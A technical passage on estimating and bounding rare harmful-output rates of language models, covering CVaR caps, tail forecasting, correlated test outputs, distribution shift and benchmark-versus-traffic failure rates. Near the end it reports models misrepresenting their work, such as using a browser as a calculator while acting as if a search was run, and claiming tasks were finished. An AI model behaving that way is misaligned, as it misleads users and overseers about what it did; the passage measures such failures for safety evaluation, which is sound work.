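Restricting t to t ≥ 0 does not change the true CVaR when losses are never negative, and it keeps the estimate from failing when the observed weights average less than 1−α. This can happen when a very harm-prone proposal produces hardly any ordinary answers. Without the restriction, the expression would then decrease without bound as t decreased. For binary harm rarer than the tail fraction, the minimum is at t = 0, and the CVaR at α = 0.999 is 1,000 times the estimated harm rate.

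Overestimates are easier to bound than underestimates. Weighted estimates are never negative, and their average never exceeds the true harm rate, even if the proposal misses some failures. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an estimate is 20 or more times the true rate is therefore at most 5%. If the cap is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of at least 20 in 10,000 is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the system exceeds it. This holds for any proposal, as long as the grader never flags a harmless output as harmful.

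Accepting a system requires an upper limit on its risk, and that limit depends on failures that may be missing from the sample. Zhao and colleagues compute intervals for probabilities near zero by repeatedly resampling their data, because the usual normal approximation fails for such small probabilities. Resampling handles skewed data well, but it can't add a kind of failure that the data don't contain, so if no sampled output is harmful, the interval runs from zero to zero.

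Whether the whole service meets a cap also depends on which prompts users send, because its harm rate is the average risk over those prompts. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 always produces harm and the others never do, which puts the service at twice the cap. A tester who knew the exact risk of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would still find no harmful prompt 82% of the time. Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it only removes uncertainty about the answers to the prompts tested.

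### Extending the trend among the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast the risk of those untested prompts. They convert each prompt-level risk q into a score,

$$s=-\ln(-\ln q),$$

which rises with q and has no upper or lower limit. A risk of one in 10,000 has a score of −2.2, and a risk of one half has a score of 0.4.

According to extreme value theory, the highest of many independent scores, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the probability that the highest score stays below s is exp(−e^(−(s−μ)/b)), with two constants μ and b. Far out in the tail, e^(−(s−μ)/b) is a small number, and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. The share of prompts with a score above s is therefore approximately

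$$P(S>s)\approx e^{-(s-\mu)/b}.$$

Its logarithm is a straight line in s. Setting the share equal to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and undoing the conversion gives the corresponding risk:

$$s_n=\mu+b\ln n,\qquad -\ln q_n=e^{-\mu}\,n^{-b}.$$

The method takes the ten riskiest of m tested prompts and divides each one's rank by m. It plots the logarithm of that share against the prompt's score and fits a straight line to the ten points. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives q_n, the forecast score of the riskiest of n prompts.

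For example, suppose that among 1,000 tested prompts, one in 100 has a risk above 0.1% (10⁻³) and one in 1,000 has a risk above 1% (10⁻²). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2, and under the fitted law it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in n. The forecast risk of the riskiest prompt is then 4.6% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million.

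With a positive b, the forecast risk always approaches 100% as n grows. That is too pessimistic if a safeguard reliably stops part of every prompt's harm. The forecast can also be too low, because if one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick unlike anything in the test, the trend among ordinary prompts won't reveal it. The case for the Gumbel family is mostly an analogy with the smooth improvement of language models during training, so trust in the forecasts has to come from their track record.

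### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used small sets of prompts to forecast the highest risk in much larger sets. In most experiments, "risk" meant the probability that the model would produce one prewritten harmful sentence, which takes much less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

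When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts, which fitted a line to the worst ten prompts, were too low 34% of the time. A baseline that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. This is a considerable improvement because underestimates give false reassurance.

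However, the average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000.

A smaller experiment used repeated sampling from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer containing key information. Estimates of the highest risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst tested prompt would remain the worst was off by an average factor of three. This result is closer to what a safety team wants to know, but the task was easier because the deployment sets had at most 10,000 prompts.

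All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest drawing representative prompts from past usage or a small beta test. They also acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes a similar forecast without fitting a tail. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

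$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The formula is correct for independent prompts when F is the true distribution. If F is instead the sample's empirical distribution, the formula gives zero probability to any risk above the highest in the sample, so unlike the fitted line, it can't be used to forecast a new extreme.

The forecasts closely matched the results on "unseen" prompts, but the test was easy. Its 7,725 prompts were 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, split at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The paper mentions no rule to keep paraphrases of one request together. Without one, the chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request land in the deployment set is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500, so almost every request in that set would have had several paraphrases in the evaluation set. Rewording can change a prompt's risk a great deal, so the paraphrases weren't duplicates, but the test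 still shows little about how well the forecasts work on new requests. Keeping all paraphrases of a request in the same set would have made the test fairer.

### Putting a fitted tail into the cap

The CVaR cap for binary harm limits the average risk over all prompts, so a forecast for the worst prompt is not enough. Jones and colleagues combine measured and fitted risks when they forecast the chance of at least one harmful output. They use the measured risks for all but the top 1/m of prompts, and the fitted line for the rest. The same split gives the average:

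$$p\approx p_{\text{measured}}+\int_m^\infty q_n\,\frac{dn}{n^2}.$$

The factor 1/n² appears because a share 1/n of prompts has a risk above q_n. Dividing p by 0.001 then gives the CVaR.

They leave error bars to future work, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Even if the tail is exactly Gumbel, ten points determine its slope b only to within about 1/√10, or 32%. The results below use the earlier example with 1,000 tested prompts and assume that the measured part contributes 4 in 100,000 to the harm rate. The line stays fixed at the one-in-100 point, and only its slope changes.

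| Slope of the fitted tail | Highest risk among 100,000 prompts | CVaR including the fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error lower | 5% | 0.05 |
| As fitted | 13% | 0.065 |
| One standard error higher | 25% | 0.09 |
| Two standard errors higher | 39% | 0.12 |

The fitted value is well below the cap of 0.1, but adding two standard errors puts it above the cap. A developer who wants about 97.5% confidence would have to reject this system or test more prompts. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that the assumed tail shape is wrong.

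Importance sampling could supply the prompt-level risks that the extrapolation needs. But noisy estimates bring back the winner's curse, so a line through the ten highest estimates may overstate the risk of untested prompts. Estimating those ten again from fresh outputs would remove most of this error, but it would not find a prompt whose estimate was low because the proposal missed the way that prompt fails.

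## When test outputs are not independent

The exact binomial test needs about 30,000 independent harmless outputs to support the cap of one harmful output in 10,000. Developers rarely collect independent outputs. Good prompts are harder to produce than answers, so many tests take several answers to each prompt. Many prompts are variants of one template. In a conversation, each reply depends on the earlier ones. A whole test may also rely on one grader with a blind spot, or on a tool that was broken that day. In each case, one harmful output makes others more likely, and each further harmless output adds less evidence.

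Failures of ordinary software also cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons: inputs can stay in a region that triggers a fault, a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, and operating conditions can become more stressful. All of these can happen to an AI agent on a long task.

### How much information clustered outputs carry

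Suppose a test has J prompts with m outputs each, or N = Jm in total. Each loss has variance σ². Two outputs from the same prompt have correlation ρ, and different prompts are independent. The variance of the total loss then contains N variances and, for each output, m−1 covariances of ρσ² with the other outputs from its prompt. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar L)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

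Statisticians call the bracket the design effect. The effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would give the same precision, is therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

When harm is binary and rarer than the tail fraction, the sample CVaR is a rescaled average, so the formula applies to it as well.

With 1,000 prompts, 100 outputs from each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 100,000 outputs carry as much information as about 1,980 independent ones. One output per prompt would give 1,000, and unlimited sampling from the same prompts would give no more than J/ρ = 2,000.

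When harm is rare, ρ is almost exactly the probability that a prompt that has just produced a harmful output will produce another on the next try. So a value of 0.5 is plausible if a few prompts cause most of the harm.

How much repeated answers help depends on which prompts the claim covers. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a developer's claim covers only the 1,000 test prompts, the repeated answers are independent and all 100,000 count. But a cap on a deployed system also covers prompts that users haven't written yet.

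Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance the same way, into noise from the choice of questions and noise from the model's varying answers. More answers per question reduce only the second kind. Wang finds that the second kind is usually larger when two models answer the same questions, so repeated answers are valuable for comparing models. They help much less in capping one model's tail risk when ρ is high.

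### What a clean test is worth

Suppose all 100,000 outputs are harmless. If they were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit on the harm rate of 0.3 in 10,000, well within the cap. With the effective sample size of 1,980, the limit is 15 in 10,000, which is fifteen times the cap.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this substitution is only a heuristic, because the design effect describes a variance and not the probability of a clean test. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which prompt-level risk follows a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, a prompt then produces 100 harmless answers with probability

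$$\prod_{k=1}^{100}\left(1-\frac pk\right)\approx e^{-5.19p}.$$

All 1,000 prompts stay clean with probability e^(−5,190p), so the test is equivalent to one with about 5,190 independent outputs. A clean result rules out rates above 5.8 in 10,000, which is still nearly six times the cap. A system exactly at the cap would pass 60% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% if the outputs were independent.

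Different patterns of risk can have the same correlation ρ, so ρ alone does not determine the answer. All the patterns below have ρ = 0.5.

| Where the harm comes from | Independent outputs the clean test is worth | Highest harm rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| A few prompts that cause harm half the time | 2,000 | 15 in 10,000 |
| Risks that follow a beta distribution | 5,190 | 5.8 in 10,000 |
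| Half from prompts that always cause harm, half spread evenly over all prompts | 50,500 | 0.6 in 10,000 |

Only the last pattern would let the developer claim compliance. The tester can't use a clean test to tell which pattern applies or to estimate ρ, because there are no failures to examine for grouping. For rare harm, the effective-sample heuristic is at least cautious, because if ρ is correct, a clean test counts for at least N_eff independent outputs under every pattern.

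A developer can avoid the problem by drawing 30,000 prompts independently and taking one output from each. The developer can also take several outputs per prompt, as long as the sample size is counted in prompts, not outputs. Several outputs from a prompt are never more likely to all be clean than a single output is, so 30,000 prompts with only clean outputs support the cap however correlated the outputs from each prompt are.

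### Correlations in real evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language model evaluation. These add the observed covariances within each cluster to the usual variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points, compared with an ordinary error of 0.44. The test was therefore only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they were separate draws. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered errors for this case.

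The correlation varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a ρ of about 0.74 among mathematics problems written from the same template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same code repository, ρ was only about 0.03.

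A small ρ can still matter if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro benchmark as clusters, with about 859 questions each. The median ρ for the difference between two models' scores was 0.001, which nearly doubles the variance. The highest was 0.036, which multiplies it by about 32. All these figures come from tests of skill, so the correlations among harmful outputs may be quite different.

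Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many clusters and, when harm is rare, some harmful outputs in the sample. If every output is harmless, the clustered standard error is zero, as is the ordinary one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small clustered tests and found that clustered confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. They recommend Bayesian models that give each cluster its own success rate.

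Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on other templates or models and widens the intervals to match. This raised their coverage to between 93% and 98% for ordinary accuracy on the concentrated tests. When all the programming tasks came from one repository, resampling whole repositories from the test itself produced intervals that never contained the true score, because a single repository gives no information about variation between repositories.

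Official guidance is less specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends several trials per item, a statement of uncertainty, and diverse items so that shared quirks have less effect. Kaur asks for the number of answers per prompt, an estimate of ρ or an upper bound on it, and a confidence limit that accounts for clustering. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found none that described the dependence among outputs.

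One of Kaur's examples is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced harmful behaviour, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the share of answers that were harmful, which the cap in the running example limits.

Adding more graders does little to reduce grading errors, because graders' mistakes are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of a response by the same model are equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Using different models helps only a little more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families was equivalent to about two independent judges.

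### Dependence that fades with distance

Successive replies in a conversation, or successive steps of an agent, differ from answers to a shared prompt because their dependence may fade. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of this. Each output is harmful with probability p overall, but an output that follows a harmful one is harmful with probability r. A run of N outputs then stays clean with probability

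$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-r)p}{1-p}\right)^{N-1}\approx e^{-(1-r)Np}.$$

The run is equivalent to about (1−r)N independent outputs. If r is 0.9, the zero-failure test needs 300,000 outputs instead of the 30,000 it would need if they were independent. The correlation between outputs k steps apart is about r^k, so with r = 0.9 it falls to about 0.5% at 50 steps. At r = 1 the correlation never falls, and the whole run counts as a single output.

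Mulumudi and colleagues prove a general result for fading dependence. They assume that the distribution stays the same over time and that a coefficient β(k), which measures how strongly outputs up to now are linked to those k or more steps later, is at most c₀e^(−c₁k^γ) for some positive constants. They keep their moment condition on the loss, with exponent λ and bound M, and write d for the complexity of the class of candidate systems. With high probability, the sample CVaR of every candidate is then within

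$$\frac{C\,M^{1/(1+\lambda)}}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{d\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{N/\ln N}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

of its true CVaR. This is the rate for independent data with N/ln N in place of N. For 100,000 outputs, N/ln N is about 8,700, and with finite variance the margin becomes 3.4 times wider. The constant C depends on how fast the dependence fades, and the theorem gives no value for it, so a developer can't use the bound to certify a particular system.

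Mulumudi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can avoid the logarithmic loss. A rough argument for γ = 1 shows why. The condition on β(k) limits how much probability the dependence can involve, and a rare failure involves very little, so a failure with probability around 1/N can come in runs of about ln N outputs without breaking the condition. A sample of N outputs then gives only about N/ln N separate chances to see it. The theorem also covers γ below 1, but by the same argument runs can then last about (ln N)^(1/γ) outputs, so the stated rate looks too optimistic for small γ.

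The theorem does not apply if the test grows by drawing more outputs from a shared prompt or template, because the first and the millionth answer to one prompt are as strongly correlated as two neighbouring answers. As N grows, the average converges to the harm rate for the prompts in the test, which may differ from the rate for all prompts. The theorem applies again if the test grows by adding new prompts with a fixed number of answers each, because the dependence does not extend from one prompt to the next. It does not apply, however, if every output shares one template or one faulty grader, because all the outputs then form a single cluster, no matter how large the sample is.

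If a tester suspects such a cluster, a long clean record can be evidence that the system is less safe. Suppose a tester is 99% sure that a system's outputs are independent and that its harm rate is half the cap. The tester assigns the remaining 1% to a system whose test outputs are either all harmless or, with probability one in 1,000, all harmful. The first system has a 22% chance of producing 30,000 harmless outputs in a row, and the second has a 99.9% chance. After such a test, the probability of the second system rises from 1% to about 4%. After 100,000 harmless outputs, it is 60%.

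Salako and Zhao find the same effect under more general assumptions. An assessor can sometimes be less confident after seeing no failures than after seeing a few, because scattered failures are evidence against a single shared cause. A tester can reduce this doubt by spreading the test over different days, servers, templates and graders.

### When one cause makes many outputs fail

Outputs can also depend on each other in use, which is a separate problem from dependence in testing. A per-output cap doesn't limit the total harm in a single day, and one cause can affect many outputs because a service usually runs the same model for all its users. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example after a configuration change or because of a bug in the software that runs it, and that aggregate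 results may not show this.

Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day, of which an average of 100 are harmful, exactly at the cap. In the first row below, harmful outputs occur independently. In the middle rows, they occur only on bad days, independently at the rate shown. In the last row, a single cause makes every output on a bad day harmful.

| Harm rate on bad days | Frequency of bad days | Correlation within a day | CVaR of daily harmful outputs, α = 0.999 |
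|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Every day | 0 | about 135 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.0009 | about 1,085 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | about 10,200 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Every output | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

With the same p, the daily CVaR is about 740 times as high when failures are fully shared as when they are independent. Even the daily CVaR doesn't distinguish the last two rows, although the worst day brings a million harmful outputs in one and about 100,000 in the other. In the last row, bad days are so rare that harmless days make up nine tenths of the tail that the CVaR averages.

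A correlation between outputs from the same day can be far too small to notice in testing and still cause most of the day-to-day variation in the number of harmful outputs in use. With 100 test outputs from each day, a correlation of 0.0009 raises the variance of the estimated harm rate by only 9%. Over a day with a million outputs, the same correlation makes the standard deviation of the number of harmful outputs 30 times what it would be if the outputs were independent.

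A test run on a single day can miss shared failures. The system in the last row would pass a one-day test of 30,000 outputs 99.99% of the time. If one day in 100 were bad, its harm rate would be 100 times the cap, and it would still pass 99% of the time. Applying the zero-failure test to days instead of outputs would take 30,000 independent days, or about 82 years. A developer can learn more by looking for the causes of shared failures, for example by testing the model under faulty configurations.

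## How far a change of inputs can move the tail

A sample describes only the distribution it came from. Suppose a developer tests a model on a million English prompts and then releases it to people who mostly write in other languages. The test gives a precise harm rate for English prompts, and ten million prompts would make it more precise, but neither sample contains any information about the other languages. The sample CVaR converges to the CVaR of the test distribution, but compliance depends on the deployment distribution.

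Corrupted test data cause the same problem. Mulumudi and colleagues propose a CVaR estimator for samples in which an adversary has corrupted some observations. Part of its error shrinks as the sample grows, but another part depends on the fraction of observations that are corrupted, and they show that no estimator can avoid this second part.

In the simplest kind of shift, the system stays the same but its inputs change for outside reasons, such as new users, topics, languages or wording. (Users and models can also react to the test itself, which is a separate problem.) Bounding the deployment CVaR then requires a limit on how far the test and deployment distributions differ. Three common measures of that difference each lead to a bound through the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev.

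### Tested cases that become more common

The density ratio w is how many times more likely a case is in deployment than in testing. If Hindi prompts make up 1% of prompts in testing and 10% in deployment, and the mix of Hindi prompts is the same in both, their density ratio is 10. An unchanged system has the same probability of giving each output to a given prompt in both settings, so the ratio for a prompt and its output together is the ratio for the prompt alone.

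Suppose the ratio is never more than c. Because the excess of a loss over a threshold is never negative,

$$E_{\text{deploy}}[(L-t)_+]=E_{\text{test}}[w\,(L-t)_+]\le c\,E_{\text{test}}[(L-t)_+]$$

for every t. Putting this into the formula for CVaR gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{deploy}}_\alpha\le\min_t\left\{t+\frac{E_{\text{test}}[(L-t)_+]}{(1-\alpha)/c}\right\}.$$

The right side is the test CVaR at the smaller tail fraction (1−α)/c. With α = 0.999 and c = 10, the developer has to average over the worst 1 in 10,000 test cases instead of the worst 1 in 1,000.

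Deployment reaches this bound if exactly those worst cases become ten times as common, which makes all other cases only about 0.1% rarer.

In the running example, a system with a test harm rate of 1 in 20,000 has a test CVaR of 0.05, half the cap. Half of its worst 1 in 10,000 outputs are harmful, so with c = 10 the deployment CVaR can reach 0.5, five times the cap. This system can tolerate a c of at most 2. To stay within the cap at c = 10, a system needs a test harm rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower, and the zero-failure test then needs 300,000 outputs instead of 30,000.

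### Cases that deployment replaces, and losses that move

The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of cases. It is also the smallest share of cases that one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the best threshold does too, and replacing one case changes its excess (L−t)₊ by at most 1. The expected excess therefore changes by at most d. Using the test distribution's best threshold for the deployment distribution gives

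$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{deploy}}_\alpha\le t+\frac{E_{\text{test}}[(L-t)_+]+d}{1-\alpha}=\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{test}}_\alpha+\frac{d}{1-\alpha}.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives the same limit in the other direction.

At α = 0.999, a change of inputs can move the CVaR by up to 1,000 times the distance. Suppose a system never causes harm on the test distribution, but a new kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 requests after release and always produces a harmful output. The distance is 1/10,000, and the CVaR rises from 0 to 0.1, which reaches the cap. If the system already had a test CVaR of 0.05, the new prompts would raise it to about 0.15.

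Total variation counts a slight change in a loss as a complete replacement, whereas the Wasserstein distance W depends on how far the loss moves. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, define W as the smallest average gap in loss over all pairings of cases from one distribution with cases from the other. It equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

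For any threshold, moving a loss by some amount changes its excess by at most the same amount. Under the best pairing, the expected excess therefore changes by at most W, and the same steps as before give

$$\left|\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{deploy}}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{test}}_\alpha\right|\le\frac{W}{1-\alpha}.$$

This bound holds even when the loss has no upper limit. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) shows that some shifts attain it, so improving it requires knowing more about the shift. The worst shifts move only the tail of the distribution.

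For binary harm, the Wasserstein distance between the losses is the difference between the two harm rates. For graded harm, it can be far smaller than the total variation distance. Suppose a harmless system starts giving slightly rude answers, with a loss of 0.01, to one request in 100. The total variation distance is 0.01, which gives a CVaR bound of 10. That bound is useless because losses cannot exceed 1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.0001, which gives a bound of 0.1. The true CVaR is 0.01, because the rude answers fill the whole tail.

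| Limit on the shift | Bound on deployment CVaR at α = 0.999 | Largest shift that keeps a test CVaR of 0.05 within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most c | Test CVaR at tail fraction 0.001/c | c = 2 |
| Total variation at most d, losses between 0 and 1 | Test CVaR + 1,000d | 1 case in 20,000 |
| Wasserstein distance at most W | Test CVaR + 1,000W | An average movement of 0.00005 |

### Inputs that the test never contained

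If users send a kind of prompt that the test could not have produced, the density ratio is infinite and the first bound gives no guarantee. Two models could behave identically on every prompt in the test distribution while one always refused the new prompts and the other always complied, and no amount of testing on that distribution would reveal the difference. Importance sampling fails in the same way when the proposal cannot produce some harmful outputs.

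Total variation still gives a bound if the developer knows how common the new prompts are. To show with 95% confidence that they make up less than 1 in 20,000 requests, the developer would need to sample about 60,000 real requests at random and find that all of them are of a kind the test covered. Someone would also have to decide what counts as the same kind. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an OpenAI researcher accepts that some failures emerge only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however extensive the testing beforehand.

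Density ratios for rare topics are hard to estimate even when the test covers them. If one prompt in a sample of 30,000 concerns some topic, the 95% interval for the topic's true share runs from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400, so the estimated ratio could be wrong by a factor of dozens.

For whole conversations, tests often differ greatly from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations and task records came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over all sets of cases, so it is at least 0.93 between these evaluations and real use, far above the 0.0001 that the cap in the running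 example allows.

Even a close imitation of real use differed too much from it for the bound to be useful. Williams and colleagues also took real conversations with GPT-5.2 and had the same model regenerate the last reply in a simulated environment. The detector labelled 5.12% of these as tests, compared with 5.38% of the originals. Multiplied by 1,000, that gap of 0.0026 already exceeds the whole scale from 0 to 1.

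The distance between the losses can be much smaller than the distance between the inputs, because most changes of input do not affect harm. But measuring the distance between the losses requires graded outputs from deployment, and a developer with 30,000 such outputs, all harmless and independently drawn, can use them to support the cap directly.

### The same request in other words

Rewording alone can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used Grok-3 to write 25 non-adversarial rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, meant to resemble different users asking for the same thing. It then used steering and importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For two requests picked at random, the original and the riskiest rewrite compared as follows.

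| Model | First request: original | First request: riskiest rewrite | Second request: original | Second request: riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

The smallest estimates are unreliable for the same reasons as other estimates of very rare failures in this work, so the exact size of the effect in orders of magnitude is uncertain. A simpler check confirms that the effect is large. For each of 100 requests, the experimenters drew 100 ordinary answers to the original and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original to 61% with the rewrite for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

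The comparison sets one original against the worst of 25 rewrites, so it would show an increase even if the original were a typical wording. It does not show that rewording makes requests riskier on average. A cap depends on the average risk over the wordings people use, but one bad wording can account for most of that average. If 24 rewrites of the second request were perfectly safe for Phi-4 and the last had a risk of 19%, the average would be 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original. If users chose the 25 rewrites equally often, this request alone would use up the whole cap at 1.3% of traffic.

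The experiment left out four biosecurity requests from the benchmark's 313 because Grok-3 refused to rewrite them. The results therefore do not cover some of the topics where a large jump in risk would matter most.

This sensitivity also makes the Wasserstein bound less useful when a developer measures distances between prompts instead of losses, for example with a score for similarity of meaning. That approach assumes that similar prompts carry similar risk. If risk changes by at most M per unit of distance between prompts, the CVaR changes by at most M times the Wasserstein distance between the two prompt distributions, divided by 1−α. But when a paraphrase can raise the risk from almost zero to 45%, M has to be very large on any scale that treats paraphrases as close together.

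A change of topic can also be enough to reach the cap. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found that Claude Fable 5 responded unacceptably to 2.3% of prompts and GPT-5.4 to 58.0%. If a service were otherwise harmless, it would reach the cap once prompts like these made up 1 in 230 requests to Claude Fable 5 or 1 in 5,800 to GPT-5.4. Ordinary conversations about children may well be easier to handle than benchmark prompts.

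### Failure rates in benchmarks and in real traffic

OpenAI has published failure rates for the same models on a benchmark and in real use. The benchmark, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used automated graders to compare it with ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the rates per 100,000 responses were as follows.

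| Category | Challenging Prompts | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16,900 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2,900 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0 | 4.6 |

In the first six rows, the benchmark rate is about 60 to 1,200 times the real one, so no single correction factor could turn one column into the other. The order changes too, since sexual content was the most common of these failures in real traffic. OpenAI gives a similar warning in its system card for the later model GPT-5.5, saying that error rates on benchmarks built from difficult cases "are not representative of average production traffic".

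A deliberately hard test can still underestimate failures in real traffic, because it may leave out kinds of difficulty that occur there. The last two rows are examples. The benchmark found no failures in non-violent wrongdoing, while real traffic had 11.4 per 100,000 turns. The running example's cap is 10 per 100,000, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have passed a category that exceeded it.

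Williams and colleagues propose testing new models on recent real conversations instead. They keep each conversation up to a user's message, let the new model write the next reply, and grade it. When a production rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, this method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

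The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

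Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. To isolate the effect of the inputs, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own period of use and to older ones from GPT-5.2's period. The rates on the two sets differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. This is encouraging, but for the system with a test CVaR of 0.05, a factor of 2.5 would still raise the CVaR to 0.125. To allow for that increase, the forecast rate would have to be at most 1 in 25,000.

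Inputs also drift while a model is in service. In weekly data from earlier models, failure rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments probably explain part of the variation within a deployment. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may be the best test inputs.

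Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a much larger shift. They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and used the failure rates to forecast those in current ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rates.

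Old public data can give a rough idea of current failure rates for ordinary conversation. But in six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind, and about two thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages.

These comparisons cover average rates for broad categories, not the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. The ChatGPT data also excluded business customers, developers using the programming interface, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the measured gaps do not apply to those uses.

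### Reweighting the test to match deployment

With logs of real requests, a developer can correct for a known difference between the mix of inputs in the test and in deployment. The developer weights each test loss by its density ratio w, then estimates the deployment CVaR with the weighted sample CVaR used for importance sampling. For example, if a topic makes up 1% of the test and 10% of the logs, each of its test outputs gets a weight of 10.

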